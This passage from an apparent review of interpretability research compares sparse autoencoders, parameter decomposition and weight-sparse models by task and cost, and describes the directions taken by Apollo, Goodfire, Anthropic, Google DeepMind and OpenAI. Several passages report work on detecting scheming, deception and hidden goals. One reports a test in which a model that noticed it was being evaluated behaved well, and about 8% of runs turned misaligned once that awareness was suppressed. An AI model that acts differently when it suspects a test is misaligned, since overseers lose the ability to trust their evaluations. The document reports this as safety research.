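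PISCES can erase only concepts that the SAE has features for. It worked best on concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worst on uranium. It also doesn't edit attention heads, which may store some knowledge too. In principle, VPD components could replace the neurons it edits, with a dictionary used to select which components to change. Nobody appears to have tried this, and no published work compares a LoRA, PISCES and a weight decomposition on the same edit.

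### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can give a model new behaviors that its developers didn't intend, and comparing the model before and after fine-tuning might reveal them. Researchers have used sparse dictionaries for this comparison, which they call model diffing. One design trains a single dictionary on both models' activations and gives each feature a separate decoder vector for each model. If a feature's decoder vector is close to zero for the original model, fine-tuning may have created the feature.

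Weights are attractive for this task because subtraction gives the exact change, $D=W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}$. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to $D$ alone. That would be better than decomposing each model and comparing the lists, because two VPD runs on the very same model already differ a good deal. They also suggest reading individual training steps through the components. If $G$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to $W$, then strengthening component $c$ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ changes the loss by about

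$$\varepsilon\,u_c^\top G\,v_c ,$$

so a negative value means that the step favours a stronger component.

These are plans, as is the "parameter diffing" that Cao and colleagues propose as an extension of ASPD. The weights-only variant of sparse weight decomposition could in principle run on every version of a model saved during training, but that is also future work. For now, anyone comparing two models has to use dictionaries, with the usual worry that a feature may reflect the text used to train the dictionary.

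### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation that holds only for the text it was derived from is of little use for safety, since the worrying cases are the ones that testers didn't foresee. Bushnaq and colleagues claim that weight components have an advantage here, and the failures of their transcoders under changed conditions give that claim some support.

The most direct evidence that components can predict something new comes from the bracket example. The components that direct attention to the opening bracket don't depend on the comma, so Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether the model would also predict a closing bracket straight after "u". The closing bracket was its top prediction, with a probability of 0.119. However, a single follow-up on nearly the same prompt is weak evidence of how well components predict behavior on unfamiliar text.

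A dictionary feature's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset used to examine it, which is a known problem here. Jørgensen and Hansen cite earlier findings of this in neurons, and they test their labels by steering for that reason. Targeted decomposition is the weakest candidate, because it describes only the part of the matrix that the target text uses. A fair test would be to write down predictions from components and from dictionary features, then check both on text that neither method was trained on.

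### What each method costs

The table lists the text or computation that each method needed and the largest model in the published work. The available figures for text and computation use different units.

| Method | Training cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 500 million tokens for each of Cao and colleagues' test SAEs | Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer |
| VPD | About 13 billion tokens | 67 million parameters, all 24 attention and MLP matrices |
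| Targeted decomposition | About 7% of VPD's computation for CSS code | 12 layers, 85 million parameters without embeddings |
| ASPD | 2 billion tokens for one matrix | Qwen-3-8B, one matrix |
| Sparse weight decomposition | A few thousand tokens for one matrix, 20.6 million for all of GPT-2 small | Qwen3.5-27B, one matrix |

VPD takes much more compute per token than an SAE. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that a decomposed matrix with $C$ components takes $2C(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ operations per token. For a 768 by 768 matrix with 1,600 components, that is about 4.9 million operations, roughly four times as many as the original matrix takes. Every reconstruction loss and every adversarial step needs its own forward and backward pass through all of these matrices. An SAE trains on activations from one place, which the model has to compute only once.

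Dictionaries also spread their training compute over more uses. Jørgensen and Hansen, like Gur-Arieh and colleagues, downloaded SAEs that others had trained. Erasing one concept from Gemma then took PISCES about $5\times10^{14}$ operations, compared with about $2.6\times10^{15}$ for ELM. For ten concepts, ELM needs ten times as many operations, while the number for PISCES hardly changes. These figures exclude SAE training, which would raise the PISCES total considerably. No comparable public library of weight components exists for a model that people use.

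### The evidence by task

| Task | Method with the best evidence | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept | Probe | Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain from SAEs | Weight components remain untested |
| Steering | Prompting | It leads on *AxBench*, and SAEs come close to LoRA after better labelling | Jørgensen and Hansen selected features that steer well |
| Finding unknown concepts | SAE | Many examples, some from very large models | No measure of what the dictionary misses |
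| Explaining one output | VPD on small models, transcoders or sparse weight decomposition on larger ones | Bracket and pronoun graphs; small circuits up to 27 billion parameters | VPD is unproven at scale, and the cheaper circuits faced no adversarial test |
| Explaining attention | VPD | One pair of components accounts for attention to recent tokens across heads | Mostly one layer of one small model |
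| Making a narrow edit | LoRA if labelled examples exist, otherwise targeted decomposition | The 947-example LoRA beat the emoticon edit; swapping "np" and "pd" worked | Vigouroux and Sharkey chose easy targets and ran no LoRA |
| Erasing a concept | SAE-guided weight editing | Gur-Arieh and colleagues report much better resistance to relearning | Half or more of the accuracy can return |
| Comparing models before and after fine-tuning | Dictionaries | Published work on model diffing | Weight-based versions exist only as proposals |
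| Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | None yet; weight components have a slight edge | One successful prediction about brackets | Nobody has run a direct comparison |

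## Where research groups have placed their bets, and why

In 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and Apollo Research all had people working on sparse autoencoders. By 2026 they had moved in quite different directions. The reasons they give concern both the methods themselves and how soon they want results. Much also seems to have depended on who worked where.

### Apollo Research turned to weights, then to other work

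Apollo Research launched in May 2023 and mainly tests AI models for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. It also had an interpretability team under Lee Sharkey. The team posted a research agenda called "Sparsify" on the forum LessWrong in April 2024, and a method called the Local Interaction Basis in May. According to its subtitle, the method finds features that matter to the computation and interact sparsely, so the team was apparently still looking for better features then.

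Later that year, Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first one and found that many of those directions split into smaller parts. In a comment on that work, Sharkey asked what training procedure would find the smaller parts directly. He wrote that Apollo was working on something he thought would do it. He was presumably referring to parameter decomposition.

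Apollo Research's *18-month update* (December 2024) confirms that the team had spent six months on a method for splitting up weights. The method was then called Sparse Parameter Decomposition, or SPD, an abbreviation that later came to stand for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition. The update cites Bussmann's result among the limitations of dictionaries, and adds that identifying a feature does not immediately show how the parameters compute it.

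Apollo's leaders also thought that most interpretability work followed the research directions of the large AI companies, and they wanted to be the organisation outside those companies that improves the methods and looks for their flaws. They don't say this is why they chose to decompose weights, but the large companies were not pursuing that method, so it suited the aim. The team's applied project used a much simpler tool, probes, to try to detect deception in language models. Early results suggested that probes could serve as one safeguard among several but were not reliable enough alone.

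The first parameter decomposition paper, on APD, appeared in January 2025. Sharkey told Filan that it combined his dissatisfaction with SAEs with Lucius Bushnaq's ideas about a theoretical foundation for decomposing networks. Apollo Research listed next steps when it announced the paper, and most of them have since happened.

| Step planned in January 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Replace gradient estimates with trained masks | SPD did this in June 2025 |
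| Find rank-one pieces first and group them later | SPD found the pieces; VPD added a grouping procedure in 2026 |
| Apply the method to transformers | VPD decomposed a four-layer language model in May 2026 |
| Start with one layer of a large language model and compare the result with SAE features | Cao and colleagues made such a comparison on single matrices in September 2026, with their own runs of VPD |

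By June 2025, Sharkey had left Apollo for Goodfire. That month's SPD paper lists all three of its authors at Goodfire, with a note that Bushnaq and Dan Braun did most of their work while at Apollo. It gives no reason for the move. Funding may have played a part, although that is only an inference. In December 2024, Apollo had about nine months of funding on average, and its leaders complained that fundraising took up much of their time. They were looking for a large funder specifically for the interpretability work.

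Apollo has since put its effort elsewhere. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It planned to spend more on research, evaluations and governance, and to build products that monitor AI agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes three areas of work. The first is research on whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. The other two are monitoring coding agents and advising governments.

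The update doesn't mention interpretability, which suggests that Apollo no longer treats it as a main line of research, though some staff may still use interpretability tools. Apollo does expect models' written reasoning to become harder to read and less reliable as evidence of what a model is doing. That would make tools for examining a model's internals more valuable, but the update doesn't propose any.

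### Goodfire works on weights and activations at once

The people who now argue for decomposing weights have ties to dictionary research. Sharkey's group joined Goodfire, which says that its staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and that many of them helped to pioneer sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to Goodfire's *Blog*, the company released SAEs for two of Meta's open Llama language models in January 2025. Sharkey himself worked on SAEs as a solution to superposition at an earlier employer, Conjecture, according to *Lee Sharkey*, his profile on the site of the research training programme MATS.

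Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 and announced another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It says its purpose is to open the "black box" to understand and edit models. A method that identifies particular weights fits that purpose well, at least in principle.

Parameter decomposition is a small part of Goodfire's output. The company's *Research* page lists 36 items from September 2024 to June 2026. Judging by the titles, three are about parameter decomposition, and two of those present the same paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Many of the others are about SAEs, probes, genomics or detecting unwanted behaviour. One describes SAE-based probes that Goodfire deployed with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, to detect personal information in text.

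Goodfire also studies the geometry of representations, including manifolds, which are curved shapes in activation space such as the circle formed by the days of the week. Two days after the VPD paper appeared in May 2026, it published *The World Inside Neural Networks* and *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* and *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* followed within two weeks.

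Goodfire lists the VPD and geometry papers under "fundamental research" and the Rakuten work under "applied research", without explaining how the fundamental lines relate. Sharkey's view that the geometry comes from later computations suggests one connection, because a good decomposition of the weights ought then to explain it. The titles of the geometry papers suggest that this work starts from the activations instead. If so, Goodfire is approaching the same question from both the weights and the activations, which is reasonable when nobody knows which is easier. It also means that one of its teams has bet on weights, but the company as a whole has not.

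Sharkey has been careful about how much to claim for parameter decomposition. He divides the field's history into waves and calls the period dominated by SAEs the second. In comments on his post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, he wrote that he had designed parameter decomposition mainly to solve the second wave's anomalies, and that its early ideas did not yet amount to a third wave. He also expected it to keep most of the second wave's ideas.

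### The reasons and open problems behind VPD

Sharkey told Filan that he wanted the method to provide "solid ground to stand on" for questions about particular behaviours, such as how a reasoning model deceives. He doubted people would ever understand everything in a large network. He thought claims based on the weights would hold up better in new situations, because the weights are what generalises. Bushnaq and colleagues have the more ambitious goal of understanding networks in terms of their parameters so that people can eventually design whole networks with the properties they want.

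One open question in the same paper is how much robustness to demand. Bushnaq and colleagues want VPD to withstand longer searches for harmful masks, but they don't think complete robustness is the ideal, because an adversary can exploit noise in parts of the network that are not in use. Suppose that 1,000 unneeded components each change a word's score by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. With all of them on, the changes cancel. If their strengths are random, the total change is typically about 0.09. If an adversary keeps only the upward ones, the score rises by 5. Requiring robustness to that adversary would force VPD to count many of these components as important, although none of them does anything useful on the token.

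Bushnaq and colleagues provisionally consider a decomposition robust enough if it survives the removals that researchers are likely to perform. This standard works for someone editing a model, who knows which components the edit will touch, but it works less well for combining many explanations into an account of the whole network, because the number of possible combinations is enormous. They say they don't know whether their current decomposition is robust enough for that.

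Grouping rank-one pieces only after training causes another problem. Suppose two pieces belong to one mechanism, and on some token one adds 3 to a score while the other subtracts 3. If they shared a mask, VPD could drop both on that token, but with separate masks the adversary can remove one and keep the other, so VPD has to count both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how often this happens. Their grouping procedure also considers only pieces that matter on the same token, so it would miss the link between the query and key pieces of an induction head, which act on different tokens.

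They would also like to replace the nearly binary measure of causal importance with a sliding scale. Each component would have a cut-off that depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to lose. The same decomposition could then give a short, rough description of a prediction or a long, precise one. Now, a user who wants a different level of detail would have to retrain with a different penalty.

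The main difficulty is that nobody has a good general measure of how simple a computation is. VPD searches for a short description of the weights that each token needs, but the researchers want a short description of the computation, including the nonlinearities. They call the weight description a proxy for the description they want and acknowledge that it may fail in ways they have not found. They expect scaling to expose more faults, and they expect later methods to resemble VPD "in spirit" even if those methods replace key parts of it.

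### Anthropic continues with dictionaries

Anthropic has the longest public record with dictionaries. Its researchers trained SAEs on a one-layer model in 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. That October they introduced crosscoders, which are dictionaries that read from and write to several layers or several models. In March 2025 they used cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The later methods did more to connect the features of different layers.

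Anthropic invests in interpretability to make models safe at the scale of its own products. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Meeting that goal requires a method that works on very large models, which favours dictionaries. But Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that their explanations are partial, and reported in 2025 that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their 2026 work includes natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary text, and research on whether language models have something like a "global workspace", a shared store of information that some neuroscientists believe the brain has.

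Anthropic has links to the researchers working on parameter decomposition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that Apollo led, has three Anthropic researchers and two from Google DeepMind among its co-authors. The VPD and SPD papers both cite this review for the faults of dictionary methods, so researchers from the leading dictionary groups have at least co-authored a document that discusses those faults. Anthropic also invested in Goodfire, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*.

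The VPD paper's acknowledgements suggest a closer scientific exchange. Bushnaq and colleagues thank Chris Olah, who leads interpretability at Anthropic, for extended written correspondence about how weight components interact at nonlinearities, the part of the problem that VPD has yet to solve. They also thank Joshua Batson and Thomas Conerly of Anthropic, among others, for detailed technical discussion. None of this amounts to a position on parameter decomposition, since an investor doesn't necessarily endorse each of a company's projects and researchers often discuss work they wouldn't do themselves. But it is evidence against the idea that the two camps ignore or dismiss each other.

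Anthropic's work on weights starts with transcoder features and computes corrected links between them. In parameter decomposition, researchers split the weight matrix first and interpret the parts afterwards.

### Google DeepMind judges methods by their uses

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In 2025 it gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of parallel work and the results of a project on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. For that project, the team wanted a classifier that would keep working on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes.

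At the end of November 2025, the Google DeepMind team made a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up complete reverse-engineering as its goal and calling for work on problems that matter directly for safety. The paper recommends trying the simplest methods first and choosing a "proxy task" for each project, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real aim.

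Much of the post is a critique of how the team had worked on SAEs. The team had measured progress by how accurately a dictionary rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say what that meant for the method's usefulness. The team had also expected a classifier built from a few readable features to generalise better than a probe, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They did help find things nobody was looking for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person or place. The team concluded that SAEs are useful for discovery but did not justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

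Its main example came from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with noticing tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda (2025) used the same case when he presented the change in a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

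This example supports the team's preference for simple methods, but it concerns a single concept that the researchers could already name. It provides little evidence about problems nobody has thought of, and the team itself says dictionaries help with those.

Several of Google DeepMind's reasons for doubting full reverse-engineering also apply to parameter decomposition, though its argument doesn't mention the method by name. One is self-repair, where other parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes something, so VPD can underestimate how important a component normally is. Another is that modern systems work over many steps, with sampled text, tools and long conversations, so even a perfect decomposition of one step would leave most of that unexplained. Sharkey, answering a similar question from Filan, said that people need to understand single steps before they can judge whether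 a chain of reasoning is faithful.

The DeepMind team calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and does not ask others to stop, but it wants researchers to judge such work by its results on tasks instead of by reconstruction error. VPD has few such results so far, and its practical tests, such as the emoticon edit and the swapped import statements, are small. Most of its published measurements concern reconstruction, sparsity and readability, which are close to the measurements the team regrets relying on.

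### OpenAI trains models that are easier to read

Sparse dictionaries and parameter decomposition both try to explain a network after ordinary training. A third option is to change the training so that the network is simpler. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* in November 2025, after training an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 in 2024.

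Some researchers train sparse models by keeping only the largest entries of every weight matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons, because reading it back would take too many weights. This directly discourages superposition, and a researcher can examine the remaining connections one by one.

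To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote simple tasks about Python code, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as possible while keeping its performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar prediction error. Some were small enough to describe completely, from how the network detects the opening quotation mark to how it chooses the closing one.

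The parts of a sparse model are its own weights, so they can't be artifacts of a decomposition method. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's later tests showed that most single weights in sparse models still lack a reliable description, so sparsity makes a model easier to read without making it transparent.

Compute is the main obstacle to training sparse models. Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, partly because current hardware processes scattered nonzero entries inefficiently. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Google DeepMind cites progress on models that are interpretable by design, but sees no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable systems.

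The other obstacle is that people want to understand the models already in use. OpenAI's team tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones by training a sparse model alongside "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. A researcher can then change something understandable in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one. These results were preliminary. The bridges also share some of the difficulties of dictionaries, because a translation can be accurate on the training text without matching the parts that the dense model uses.

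Weight-sparse models could still be useful test cases for the other two approaches. They would allow the same kind of check on attention that Korznikov and colleagues' model allows on MLPs.

### An academic group combines the methods

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, of the University of Florida, developed the joint method ASPD. They accept the main criticism of both sparse dictionaries and parameter decomposition. This gave them a reason to combine the two, which a group with a long history of working on one of them might not have had.

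Their choices also reflect what a smaller group can do. They used open models, decomposed one matrix at a time in the larger ones, and built on established SAE techniques. This let them work with models about 120 times the size of Goodfire's, and it produced the only direct comparison of dictionary-guided components with VPD. But they ran VPD differently from Goodfire, and a fuller comparison, on all the matrices of a large model at once, would probably require a company's resources.

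### Why the choices differ

Research groups are divided partly because dictionary methods are readier for large models than parameter decomposition is. A February 2026 post on Goodfire's blog describes collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters, about 15,000 times as many as the model that Goodfire's weights team decomposed three months later. Collecting activations is only the first step towards a dictionary, but a group that has to examine a frontier model this year can at least begin. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have to do so because they release such models and must test them.

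Goodfire's weights team and OpenAI's sparse-model team both put faithfulness first, but they make opposite trade-offs to get it. Goodfire's team keeps the original model, though its search for the model's parts is imperfect and takes a lot of compute. OpenAI's team instead works with a different model, built so that its parts are exact. Neither team has shown that its approach works on models as large as the ones people use.

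The groups also disagree about how much understanding safety work requires. Google DeepMind points to cases in which partial understanding was enough. It wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that very capable AI arrives within two to five. Sharkey argues that partial explanations based on activations may fail in the situations that matter most. These views are compatible in principle. In June 2025, Sharkey guessed that a scalable version of parameter decomposition would take between three months and three years, well within DeepMind's ten-year limit. In practice, they disagree about whether to keep funding a method that still has few results on real tasks.

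Finding a hidden goal in a model might be a fair task for VPD. In this task, which the DeepMind team praises, some researchers train a goal into a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. The model that Goodfire decomposed only continues text and is probably too small to have a goal worth finding, so VPD would first have to work on a larger model.

Staff moves also affect which groups work on parameter decomposition. Sharkey, Bushnaq and Braun co-wrote all three main papers on the method, from APD to VPD. They continued the work after leaving Apollo, which doesn't appear to have pursued it since. Bussmann, whose work on splitting SAE features Apollo had cited as evidence against dictionaries, later trained the transcoders for the VPD paper's comparison. Because so few people are involved, the lack of parameter decomposition work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind is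 weak evidence that those companies considered and rejected it.
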